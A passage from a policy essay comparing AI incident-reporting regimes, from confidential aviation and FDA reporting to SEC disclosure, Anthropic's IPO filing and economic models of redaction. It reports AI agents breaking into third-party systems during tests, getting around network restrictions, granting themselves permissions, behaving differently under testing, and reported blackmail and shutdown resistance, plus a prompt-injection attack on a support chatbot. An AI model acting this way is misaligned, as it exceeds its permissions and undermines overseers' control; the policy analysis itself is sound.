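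Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, searched MAUDE after a stapler locked up during an operation and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Robert Califf, who had run the FDA until 2017, had never heard of alternative summary reports. Neither had an engineer who advised hospitals on buying devices, nor the device experts at ECRI, a non-profit that publishes an annual list of the top medical technology hazards. People who knew only the public figures had no reason to suspect that a much larger set existed.

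The FDA had started winding down the programme before the investigation appeared. In 2017 it revoked most exemptions and began requiring manufacturers to enter the total number of summarised events in MAUDE. After the investigation, it announced that it would end the programme and release the data. In June 2019 it revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions, citing transparency. By then, according to someone who attended its meeting, an expert panel had recommended stricter regulation of staplers. The FDA had held the extra stapler reports for years when it later moved the devices to a higher risk class.

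This history offers little evidence about whether confidentiality makes companies more candid, because the FDA created the exemptions to reduce paperwork rather than to encourage nervous companies to report. If anything, it suggests that a legal duty can keep companies reporting even when their reports are public. The manufacturer Medtronic filed 1,000 public reports of staple malfunctions or injuries in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after losing its exemption, though these counts don't measure how frank the reports were. The more serious problem for confidential reporting is that the FDA had the information and the power to act, yet surgeons did not get a warning they could have used.

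### What frontier AI reporting lacks

Confidential reporting works best when an independent body analyses the reports, warns the people who can prevent a repeat, and publishes the lessons. ASRS does all of this. The FDA analysed its summaries internally but gave doctors almost no access to them and published little they could learn from.

There is little direct evidence about AI so far. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim had found incident reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI only in China, the EU, California and South Korea. Like NASA, California's office has little power over those who report to it, but it has no duty to find the causes of incidents or warn other developers. Developers can also be fined under California's law for failing to report, but the law does not guarantee leniency to those that do. New York's annual report must at least recommend changes to the law, while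 the EU does not require any lessons to be published.

Analysing the reports would take expertise that governments may not have. Gailmard and colleagues note that the federal AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic. NASA's analysts include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, who can recognise when a report that seems minor describes a serious hazard. An AI incident office would need people who could do the same with a developer's test logs.

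Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser ones. A government could then still punish serious failures while offering ASRS-style protection for near misses, most of which developers don't have to report under California's law. A developer whose agent escaped through a misconfigured test network could report the mistake without fear of a fine, and an independent analyst could warn other developers with similar networks.

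## The case for publishing incident reports

Incident reports could be public by default. A developer would then have to justify withholding any passage, as California and New York already require for published safety frameworks. In the hypothetical break-in, the developer could black out the freight company's name and the place where the agent found the password. It would have to publish the rest, including the date an engineer noticed, the network error, the two earlier entries in February and the monitoring that covered one test run in five.

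The freight company could compare this account with its own server logs and object if they didn't match. Other developers could check whether their test networks were open to the internet, without waiting for an official to decide to warn them. A published report of the first crew's near miss outside Dulles could have warned TWA's pilots in 1974. Customers could switch developers, insurers could charge careless ones more, and voters could demand stricter rules, whereas an anonymised annual total gives them little to act on.

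### What press reports can teach

The public already has a record of AI failures, but developers have contributed little to it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, when companies were repeating the same mistakes because nobody kept a shared record of them.

Databases of this kind rely heavily on press coverage, so they are best at recording harm that someone outside the developer noticed. McGregor's examples include a chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide and face-swapping software that got past financial identity checks. Enough similar cases can reveal a trend. The Guardian used the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had become "industrial" in scale. The OECD based its framework for reporting AI incidents partly on the database's work.

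Press reports can rarely explain why a system failed, because most of the evidence is in the developer's logs. They also leave out most near misses. A journalist would have learned of the freight company break-in only if somebody at one of the two companies had talked. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from press reports either, because the reports don't record how often a system worked as intended.

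McGregor hoped that companies and governments would fill these gaps with their own records, but eight years later few have. He thinks companies understand the causes of AI failures best and are the most reluctant to document them.

### Companies named in public audits

Tests of facial analysis software offer some evidence of what happens when outsiders publish a company's failures. In May 2017, researchers tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii classified the gender of people in photographs. The products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies an anonymised version of their study, Gender Shades, in December 2017 and published it with the companies' names two months later.

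Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions of their products. The retest also covered Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had left out. The table shows the gap between each product's highest and lowest error rates across four groups, darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
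|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

Without 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, this comparison can't show that they improved more slowly. Results from after the retest named Amazon are more telling. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) found that by October 2019 Amazon's gap on the same task was 0.5 points. The paper used different photographs, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with Amazon's earlier one. But Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points on the new photographs.

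The improvement was narrow. On age estimation, which the earlier audits had not tested, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points, compared with 11 for Clarifai. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors examine. A developer that publishes a report on one break-in might similarly correct the network setting involved but leave related faults alone.

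IBM had run its own version of the test on its updated product and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. The retest found an error rate of 16.97%. Outsiders could make this comparison because IBM sold access to the product. They can't do the same for a developer's internal tests or unreleased models, so they depend on what the developer reports.

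Naming the companies had political effects too. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to police. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to three federal agencies.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

Publication may achieve little if few people see the report. A US mine safety rule provides an unusual test of this because it required companies to repeat information that was already public.

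In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a mine safety provision to that year's financial reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act. Mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to include serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths in their annual and quarterly reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the owner had to file a separate notice within four business days. These duties applied whether or not the information was material to investors. The federal mine safety agency had been posting inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000.

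*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines. The federal mine safety agency inspected both groups, but only the SEC-registered owners had to repeat their mines' safety records in financial reports. If this requirement affected safety, the two groups' records should have diverged after it took effect.

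The published study found that citations, injuries and labour productivity fell at the mines covered by the rule. The figures below come from its 2016 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, which covers 2002 to 2013. Relative to mines outside the rule, citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries per hour worked by 13%. The citation analysis included 2,726 mines subject to the rule and 23,533 others.

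Christensen and colleagues tested several other explanations. The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule and had responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine. Minor citations fell too, whereas they would probably have risen if inspectors had started recording serious violations as minor ones to keep them out of the financial reports. Listed companies did not sell their most dangerous mines to private owners more often. The improvement came with a 7.1% fall in coal output per hour worked, which the researchers estimate raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

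The website listed each mine separately, often under the name of a subsidiary, so outsiders had trouble working out which parent company was responsible. The new reports combined a company's mines in one place. Senior managers had to certify the reports every quarter, which may have drawn their attention to safety or made them ashamed of a poor record.

Investors also responded to the urgent notices. Before the rule, share prices barely moved after the agency issued an imminent danger order. Once companies had to file notices too, their shares fell an average of 0.7% relative to the market over five trading days, though the estimate is only weakly significant. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the business school where three of the study's authors worked, reports that mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when an order appeared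 in a company filing as when it appeared only on the agency's website.

However, Olsen et al. (2020), in *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, found no market reaction to coal companies' periodic safety disclosures, and usually none to an accident that killed one miner. Quarterly reports move share prices less than urgent notices do, perhaps because the agency has posted the same citations long before. Share prices may therefore have contributed little to the safety improvement.

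The mine study suggests that AI incident reports would have more effect in system cards and company filings, which customers and investors already read, than on a government website alone. It doesn't measure the effect of releasing confidential records, because the mine records were public throughout. The mine citations were written by government inspectors, who visited underground mines at least four times a year, whereas AI developers would be reporting on themselves, so even a prominent report could be incomplete. *Identification and generalizability in accounting research* (Glaeser and Guay, 2017) discusses how far the mine results apply to other disclosures in SEC filings.

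### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

Publishing performance records can also make behaviour worse. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of risk that weren't in the data, and could improve their published rates by turning away patients who showed them.

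*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. The report cards led to more bypass operations overall and shifted them toward healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

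The report cards had some benefits. NBER's research summary, *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, notes that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards harmed patients on balance, at least in the short run.

Earlier studies credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements in care, but they looked only at patients who had the operation. Deaths in that group can fall because surgeons are operating on fewer very sick patients, even if the patients they turn away do worse. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by also following elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Nearly all were emergency admissions, so surgeons had little influence over who was in the group.

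### Whether developers would look for fewer failures

If incident reports were published, AI developers might avoid the tests most likely to go wrong, or record incidents as ordinary bugs. A developer that tested very little could then publish the cleanest record. Fear of punishment discourages candour with regulators, and it would probably be stronger if everyone could read the reports.

McGregor points to lawsuits in particular, because a detailed account of a failure would help anyone suing the company. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits were pending. He says many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which provide some of the same information without the label "harm".

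McGregor's own recommendations are more cautious than publishing by default. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing liability. He wants governments to start with security incidents, which they have long handled. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting that begins with voluntary steps.

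Confidential reporting would remove only part of the legal risk, since people who sue a developer may be able to obtain its internal records anyway. Publication adds to the risk mainly because potential claimants learn about the incident.

If developers had to publish how much they tested, they would also find it harder to look safe by testing less. One incident in 10,000 fully monitored runs might then look better than none in 500 runs with little monitoring. Reports that explain individual failures are also harder for companies to manipulate than a single score, although journalists could still count the reports and rank developers by the total.

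Keeping performance records private might remove the benefits of reporting as well as the harm. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post on later research, concludes that report cards improve quality and affect which patients surgeons choose only when the report cards are public.

Legal duties and independent checks can limit under-reporting, at least of serious events. The mine study counted only injuries that killed someone, disabled them permanently or kept them off work for at least a week, because workers sometimes don't report minor ones. Failing to report a mine injury can bring up to five years in prison. An AI incident that kills someone or shuts down a company's systems would also be hard to hide, because the victims would have reason to speak up. But outsiders rarely discover near misses, so a duty to publish every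 one would give a developer a reason to stop logging them.

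## The case for relying on investor disclosure rules

Listed companies in the US already have to warn investors about anything that could seriously hurt the business. A bad AI failure can bring lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Supporters of relying on these rules argue that securities law will force companies to disclose the failures that matter, so governments don't need a separate reporting system for AI. Anyone can read the filings, unlike the incident reports that California collects, and the penalties can be much larger. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, whereas Facebook paid the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $100 million in 2019 over misleading warnings in its filings.

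The SEC prefers to rely on materiality and has declined to adopt disclosure rules specific to AI, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, who cite a December 2025 speech by its chair, Paul Atkins. One attraction of this approach is that nobody has to decide in advance which models are dangerous, because materiality depends on whether investors would care about the information. California's law instead uses a computing threshold, which engineers may one day find a way around.

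### What companies must tell investors

An SEC rule called Item 105 requires companies to describe the material factors that make their shares a risky investment. It discourages warnings that could apply to any business. Companies must disclose material changes to these risk factors in their quarterly reports. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a count by the Conference Board, a business research group, in which the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

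Companies disclose important news between periodic reports on Form 8-K, normally within four business days. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, compare the form to a breaking news bulletin. Some events, such as a bankruptcy, always require a filing, while others require one only if the company judges them material. In 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05, which covers material cybersecurity incidents, and began requiring companies to explain each year how they manage cyber risks.

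The four business days under Item 1.05 start when the company decides that an incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. A company that finds a break-in on 9 March and decides on 9 April that it is material has four business days from 9 April to disclose it, although it may not delay the decision unreasonably. California's deadline runs from discovery.

Item 1.05 also covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. In the invented incident, the freight company would therefore have to file if it were listed and the break-in were material to it, but the developer probably wouldn't have to. The developer could voluntarily announce the break-in under Item 8.01, which covers other events that a company thinks investors may want to know about.

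### Warnings about things that have already happened

A typical risk factor describes something that "could" happen. If it has already happened, the warning may be a half-truth, a statement that misleads by omission. Allmendinger and colleagues point to three companies that settled SEC charges of this kind.

The SEC has brought cases against companies that told investors a problem might occur when it already had. Yahoo's security staff learned in late 2014 that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, but until 2016 the company described a large breach in its filings as something that might happen. Yahoo, by then called Altaba, paid $35 million in 2018 to settle. Facebook learned in 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data, but for more than two years it told investors only that such misuse "may" occur. The publisher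 Pearson described a data breach as a hypothetical risk in 2019, after hackers had stolen millions of student records from it, and later paid $1 million. All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the SEC was right.

In 2023, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Facebook shareholders' claims against the company could go ahead. In its view, a warning that presents a known event as hypothetical can mislead investors even if the company doesn't yet know how much damage the event will do. Other federal appeals courts apply this reasoning more narrowly. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding whether the Ninth Circuit was right, so the outcome of similar cases may depend on where shareholders sue.

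In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that private investors can't sue over a "pure omission" under Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against misleading statements to investors. They can sue only if the omission made a statement misleading. Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil, and a new international shipping rule threatened demand for it. Moab, an investor, sued because Macquarie's filings had not discussed the rule. To illustrate the difference between silence and a half-truth, the Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them only that he had dessert.

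The SEC can still act against a company for omitting a fact that Item 105 or another rule requires it to disclose. A separate law also lets shareholders sue if the registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public, leaves out a material fact that the rules required. Staying silent is therefore legally riskier for a company when it goes public than in a later quarterly report.

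In its May filing, the invented developer said that an agent "could" enter another company's system, although agents had already done so three times. If the break-ins were material, this wording would resemble Facebook's. The developer might have been safer from shareholder lawsuits if it had left the subject out. Mentioning only the March break-in would not fully protect it either, because investors might assume it was the only one.

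### A proposed form for AI incidents

Strauss and colleagues agree that materiality should decide what companies disclose, but they think the existing forms don't get companies to disclose enough about AI. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. The filings mostly covered commercial agreements and financial results, and rarely mentioned safety. A language model classified about two-thirds of them as positive in tone. The largest technology companies made few of the filings, with 14 from Amazon, 12 from Meta and nine from Alphabet.

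These figures show that companies seldom use the form to report AI failures, but not that they are hiding material ones, since they may have had none to report. Strauss and colleagues also found that companies put many AI announcements under the voluntary Item 8.01, which the researchers take as a sign of confusion about where such news belongs.

One proposal would add a new 8-K item for AI incidents, modelled on Item 1.05. A company would file when an AI failure or change had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. The proposal's examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage, an error that forces a company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on.

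Because the proposal defines an incident by its effect on the business, it would exclude most near misses. It might also exclude the freight company break-in, unless the break-in led to a lawsuit or the developer lost customers over it. In some ways the proposal would require less than California's law, which covers certain kinds of harm whether or not they affect the developer's finances.

Another part of the proposal might reveal more about safety. Strauss and colleagues want annual reports to include a permanent section on how a company tests and monitors its AI systems, how it responds when something goes wrong, who is responsible, and which outside suppliers it depends on. Standard digital labels would let researchers compare companies. A developer that monitored one test run in five would have to describe its monitoring even in a year without a material incident. Unless the SEC asked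 for figures, however, the developer could write only that it monitors its systems.

They also want the SEC to issue guidance with specific examples, as it did for cybersecurity in 2011. However, guidance can produce more warnings while making each one less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies' cyber warnings had been associated with later breaches, but that the link weakened after the 2011 guidance, when companies began to warn about cyber risks regardless of their exposure.

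Private companies would remain outside the system. Before 2012, a US company generally had to start filing public reports once it had 500 shareholders of record. A law passed that year raised the limit to 2,000 in most cases and stopped counting employees paid in shares. An investment vehicle still counts as one shareholder, no matter how many people invest through it. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind such vehicles and limit how much money a company can raise privately before it has to register, for instance to $1 billion over its lifetime.

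### How incidents compare with filings

If the existing rules work, companies should have warned investors about a type of AI failure before it happened, or at least soon afterwards. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this with 9,001 incidents that occurred between 2016 and September 2026, taken from three public databases. They identified the companies that provided or used the AI system in each incident. No SEC-registered company was involved in 6,771 of them. For 1,901 of the rest, they could compare an annual report from before the incident with a later filing.

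The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and the companies' AI warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security weaknesses and false information. A human coder agreed closely with the main model on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. The researchers then checked whether each company's filings mentioned the relevant type of risk before and after the incident.

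In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet had not disclosed a matching risk before the change, nor did it in its next filing.

| Did the company disclose the type of risk? | Incidents | Share of 1,901 |
|---|---|---|
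| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The filings deserve credit for half at most, because a company passed the test if it had mentioned the right type of risk, even in one general sentence. Alphabet, for example, warned that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content, inaccuracies", which could cover thousands of different failures. The researchers checked 94 of the incidents for which companies had made disclosures both before and after. The main model classified the warning as describing the right kind of harm in 89 of them, but in 43 of those 89 the warning concerned the company's AI in general or a different system. Tesla's warnings about crashes involving its driver-assistance software were much more specific.

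Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. *The AI Incident Disclosure Shadow* (2026), an earlier study by Samir Chincholikar and Robin Chawla, reached a similar result with a smaller sample. It traced 307 incidents at 21 companies into their US filings and found four specific disclosures (1.3%) and three that surfaced through legal consequences.

Meta's filings show the difference between warning of a risk and reporting an incident. In January 2026, Meta told investors that its AI work exposed it to attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone uses text to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. That April, hackers got Meta's customer support chatbot to give them control of Instagram accounts, including the former Obama White House account. Meta reworded the warning in its next filing but added nothing about this type of risk, so an investor would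 not have learned of the attack from that passage.

The share of incidents whose type of risk companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This is the best evidence that the existing rules can adapt without new ones for AI. But the number of such incidents stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter. The share fell because the databases recorded more incidents of types that companies had started to mention.

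Companies' own AI incidents don't seem to have prompted many disclosures either. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions when a company began disclosing a type of AI risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and 27% came in the first three months of 2024. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. Most companies apparently added AI warnings because AI had become a prominent subject.

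UK annual reports show the same pattern. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share of reports mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. UK guidance asks companies to describe risks specific to them, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained disclosure that the study classed as substantive.

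A substantive passage had to explain how the risk could arise and what the company was doing about it. Stating the amount spent on making three named systems comply with the EU AI Act would have qualified, but saying that AI "may impact our business" did not. The researchers rated each report by its most common type of passage, so some of the remaining reports may have included an informative paragraph among many generic ones.

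Only seven of the 9,821 UK reports disclosed harm that AI had already caused. Most UK listed companies buy AI systems rather than develop them, so many may have had no harm to disclose. The study doesn't compare reports with known incidents, so it can't show how many companies left incidents out. It does show that a reader relying on annual reports would find many warnings about AI but almost no account of what had gone wrong.

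### Harms that cost the company nothing

How well filings cover an incident depends heavily on who it harms. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable behaviour and security breaches. They did so for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to news and other public information, and the concentration of power. Coverage of these social harms barely improved, with companies failing to disclose the risk in 99% of cases before 2024 and 96% afterwards.

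Companies might disclose more types of technical risk and so match more technical incidents by chance. To test this, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within the same year. Chance alone would have produced earlier warnings for 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. The filings therefore did only slightly better than chance on system failures, but chance does not explain why so few social harms had earlier warnings.

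Financial materiality is one possible explanation. A car owner can sue the manufacturer when the car's software fails, but when a search engine takes traffic away from independent newspapers, the damage spreads across their readers and the wider public, and few people have a claim. Even filings that cover a risk often describe it only as a threat to the company. In 245 of 383 disclosed incidents involving AI system safety and failures, the matching passages named only the company as harmed.

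Allmendinger and colleagues take this as support for double materiality, under which the hypothetical developer would have to consider the freight company's customers even if none of those customers could make the developer pay. They add that developers already promote their products by citing benefits to society, while their filings mainly list risks to investors.

The main objection is that securities filings exist to protect investors, while protecting everyone else is the job of other agencies. Requiring companies to disclose every social harm might also bury investors in information they don't need, as the Supreme Court feared when it set the materiality standard. But Congress has made exceptions. For example, it required mine owners to report safety records whether or not they were material.

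Double materiality might not lead companies to disclose much about AI without more specific rules. The EU applies the principle in its sustainability reporting standards, but none of their ten topics specifically covers AI. A company could also judge a social harm too small or uncertain to report, just as it can now with a financial one.

Governments could instead make harmful incidents expensive enough that companies would have to disclose them under the existing rules. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI, which any investor would notice. California's maximum fine of $1 million would make little difference. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, based on the revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*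 (2026).

The study measured what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been expensive. If so, companies may have broken the existing rules, and better enforcement would help. But if most cost nothing, companies would still not disclose them under stricter enforcement of the same rules.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's stock market listing shows what these rules can make a frontier developer disclose. Its registration statement (Form S-1) became public on 26 October 2026, almost five months after Anthropic (2026) announced a confidential draft on 1 June. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion.

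The public had a little over three weeks to read the S-1 before Anthropic set its IPO price. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, who are less able than large funds to question a company directly. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results, including an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the previous quarter.

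Anthropic's published IPO filing contained more about risks than the confidential draft Reuters had seen, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. The SEC reviews drafts and can ask for changes, so its staff may have requested some of the additions. Anthropic's lawyers may also have added them on their own, or new events may have made them necessary.

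The most serious of the several past events reported in the S-1 are break-ins by four models, described on page 48, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*. A testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, and the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model was attempting an impossible task when it found a password that gave it administrator access. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations, which it did not name, and had found no evidence that the models had coordinated or tried to escape oversight.

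| Subject | What Anthropic reported as having happened | What it presented as a possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Access to outside systems | Four models entered third-party systems during tests | More autonomous models could cause more severe harm |
| Training | It delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft | Further pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors |
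| Model behaviour | Its own and other companies' models had got around network restrictions and given themselves unauthorised permissions | Models may behave differently when they detect a test |
| AI that helps build AI | Claude models write code, run experiments and help evaluate later models | Models could pass on hidden flaws, and Anthropic might notice a sudden acceleration only afterwards |
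| Catastrophe | None | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

In places, Anthropic linked a warning to a past event. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of autonomous AI having unintended results. The half-truth cases give companies a strong reason to do this. If Anthropic had warned only that a model "could" enter someone else's system, shareholders could have compared the warning with Facebook's.

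News coverage of the break-ins, blackmail and resistance to shutdown sometimes lost this distinction. CBS News said that models "could" blackmail people or resist shutdown, while Diario Popular reported that, according to Anthropic, such attempts had already occurred.

At least some information about the break-ins was public almost three months before the S-1, though. In July, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covered Anthropic's own account of three breaches, although Hindustan Times described the break-ins as previously undisclosed. Investor disclosure rules gave Anthropic a legal reason to describe the incidents again in a document it can be sued over, and to list them alongside other risks to the business.

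Opinions differ on how frank the warnings are. The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) highlights Anthropic's admission that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The blogger thezvi, who read Anthropic's disclosure closely, thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with controlling AI as ordinary business matters.

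Companies use one risk factors section for every kind of threat, so an investor might read a warning about human extinction as routine legal caution. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon and the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the other risks. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies stock market listings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

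The S-1 is more precise about money. Anthropic reported agreeing to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business. Securities rules still let companies black out some immaterial, commercially sensitive terms in the contracts they attach. These sums plainly matter to a reasonable investor, but the value of a safety test, or of a near miss that caused no financial loss, is harder to express in terms securities law recognises.

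Investors who dislike what a company discloses have limited power to change its conduct. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote. A separate trust, set up to represent the company's public mission, elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can sell their shares or sue over misleading statements, but they can't outvote the founders.

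A public listing doesn't guarantee that investors get enough information about safety either. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Encode AI published an account of a letter in which the founders of Guidelight AI Standards, a new watchdog, argue that investors need more disclosure to fully assess SpaceX's AI safety risks.

OpenAI had planned to go public in 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had delayed the listing to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Until OpenAI lists its shares or has to register for another reason, it doesn't have to publish risk factors or file an 8-K after an incident. Anti-fraud rules still apply to what it tells its private investors, but the public has no right to see those statements.

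## Whether investors treat a redaction as bad news

Investor disclosure rules need less enforcement if investors penalize companies for withholding information. If investors assumed the worst about anything a company left out, its managers would gain little by hiding anything except the very worst news. In the 1980s, economists worked out when investors should make that assumption. Accounting researchers have since looked for evidence that they do in US securities filings, where companies black out parts of their commercial contracts. Nobody appears to have run the same tests on redacted AI safety reports, so nearly all the evidence below comes from contracts.

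### What silence should cost

Suppose a firm's true value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Its managers know the number and investors don't. The managers can prove it at no cost or say nothing, but they can't lie.

Suppose firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each firm can prove its own value. If every firm stayed silent, investors would pay the average, 50, so any firm worth more than 50 would rather prove its value. Investors would then know that a silent firm was worth between 0 and 50, and would pay only 25. That would give firms worth between 25 and 50 a reason to disclose too, and the price of a silent firm would fall to 12.5. This would continue until every firm worth more than 0 had disclosed. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981.

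The end point takes one line of algebra. Call the value below which firms stay silent *t*. Silent firms are then worth *t*/2 on average, so investors pay *t*/2 for them. A firm worth exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two choices:

t = t/2, so t = 0

Every firm discloses except one worth nothing, which gains nothing by disclosing. Regulators would only need to punish lies, without requiring disclosure.

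Real companies keep plenty to themselves, and one reason is that disclosure can be costly. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, added a fixed cost to the model. Say that disclosing costs the firm 10, because competitors learn something useful. A firm worth *t* gets *t* − 10 if it discloses and *t*/2 if it doesn't:

t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

Firms worth less than 20 stay silent, and investors pay 10 for each. A firm worth 18 stays silent because disclosure would leave it with 8, not because it has a terrible secret. Investors can't tell it from a firm worth 2, so they pay the same for both.

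Investors learn less from a firm's silence when disclosure costs more. If disclosure costs 30, firms worth up to 60 stay silent, and investors pay 30 for each of them. If it costs 50 or more, no firm discloses, so silence is not bad news. A company therefore benefits if investors believe that its secrets are valuable to competitors, whether or not they are. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) surveys the models that followed.

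Ronald Dye proposed another reason for silence in 1985, which is that some managers have nothing to disclose. Disclosure is free again, but half of firms have no information about their own value, and they can't prove that they have none. These firms are worth 50 on average. In the other half, a share *t*/100 of firms stay silent, and they are worth *t*/2 on average. Investors pay the average value of everyone who is silent, and a firm worth exactly *t* is again indifferent:

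t = [½ × 50 + ½ × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [½ + ½ × (t/100)]

Multiplying out gives t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so *t* is about 41. Investors pay 41 for a silent firm, only a little below the 50 they would pay if they knew nothing, because firms with bad news can hide among those that have no news. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of uninformed firms.

| Share of firms with nothing to disclose | Informed firms stay silent below | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
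|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 49 | 5% |

Dye's model fits AI safety uncomfortably well, but it takes the share of uninformed firms as given, and a developer can choose how much to find out. If the developer in the invented break-in had monitored no test runs, it would have had no February entries to hide.

### Whether people are sceptical enough

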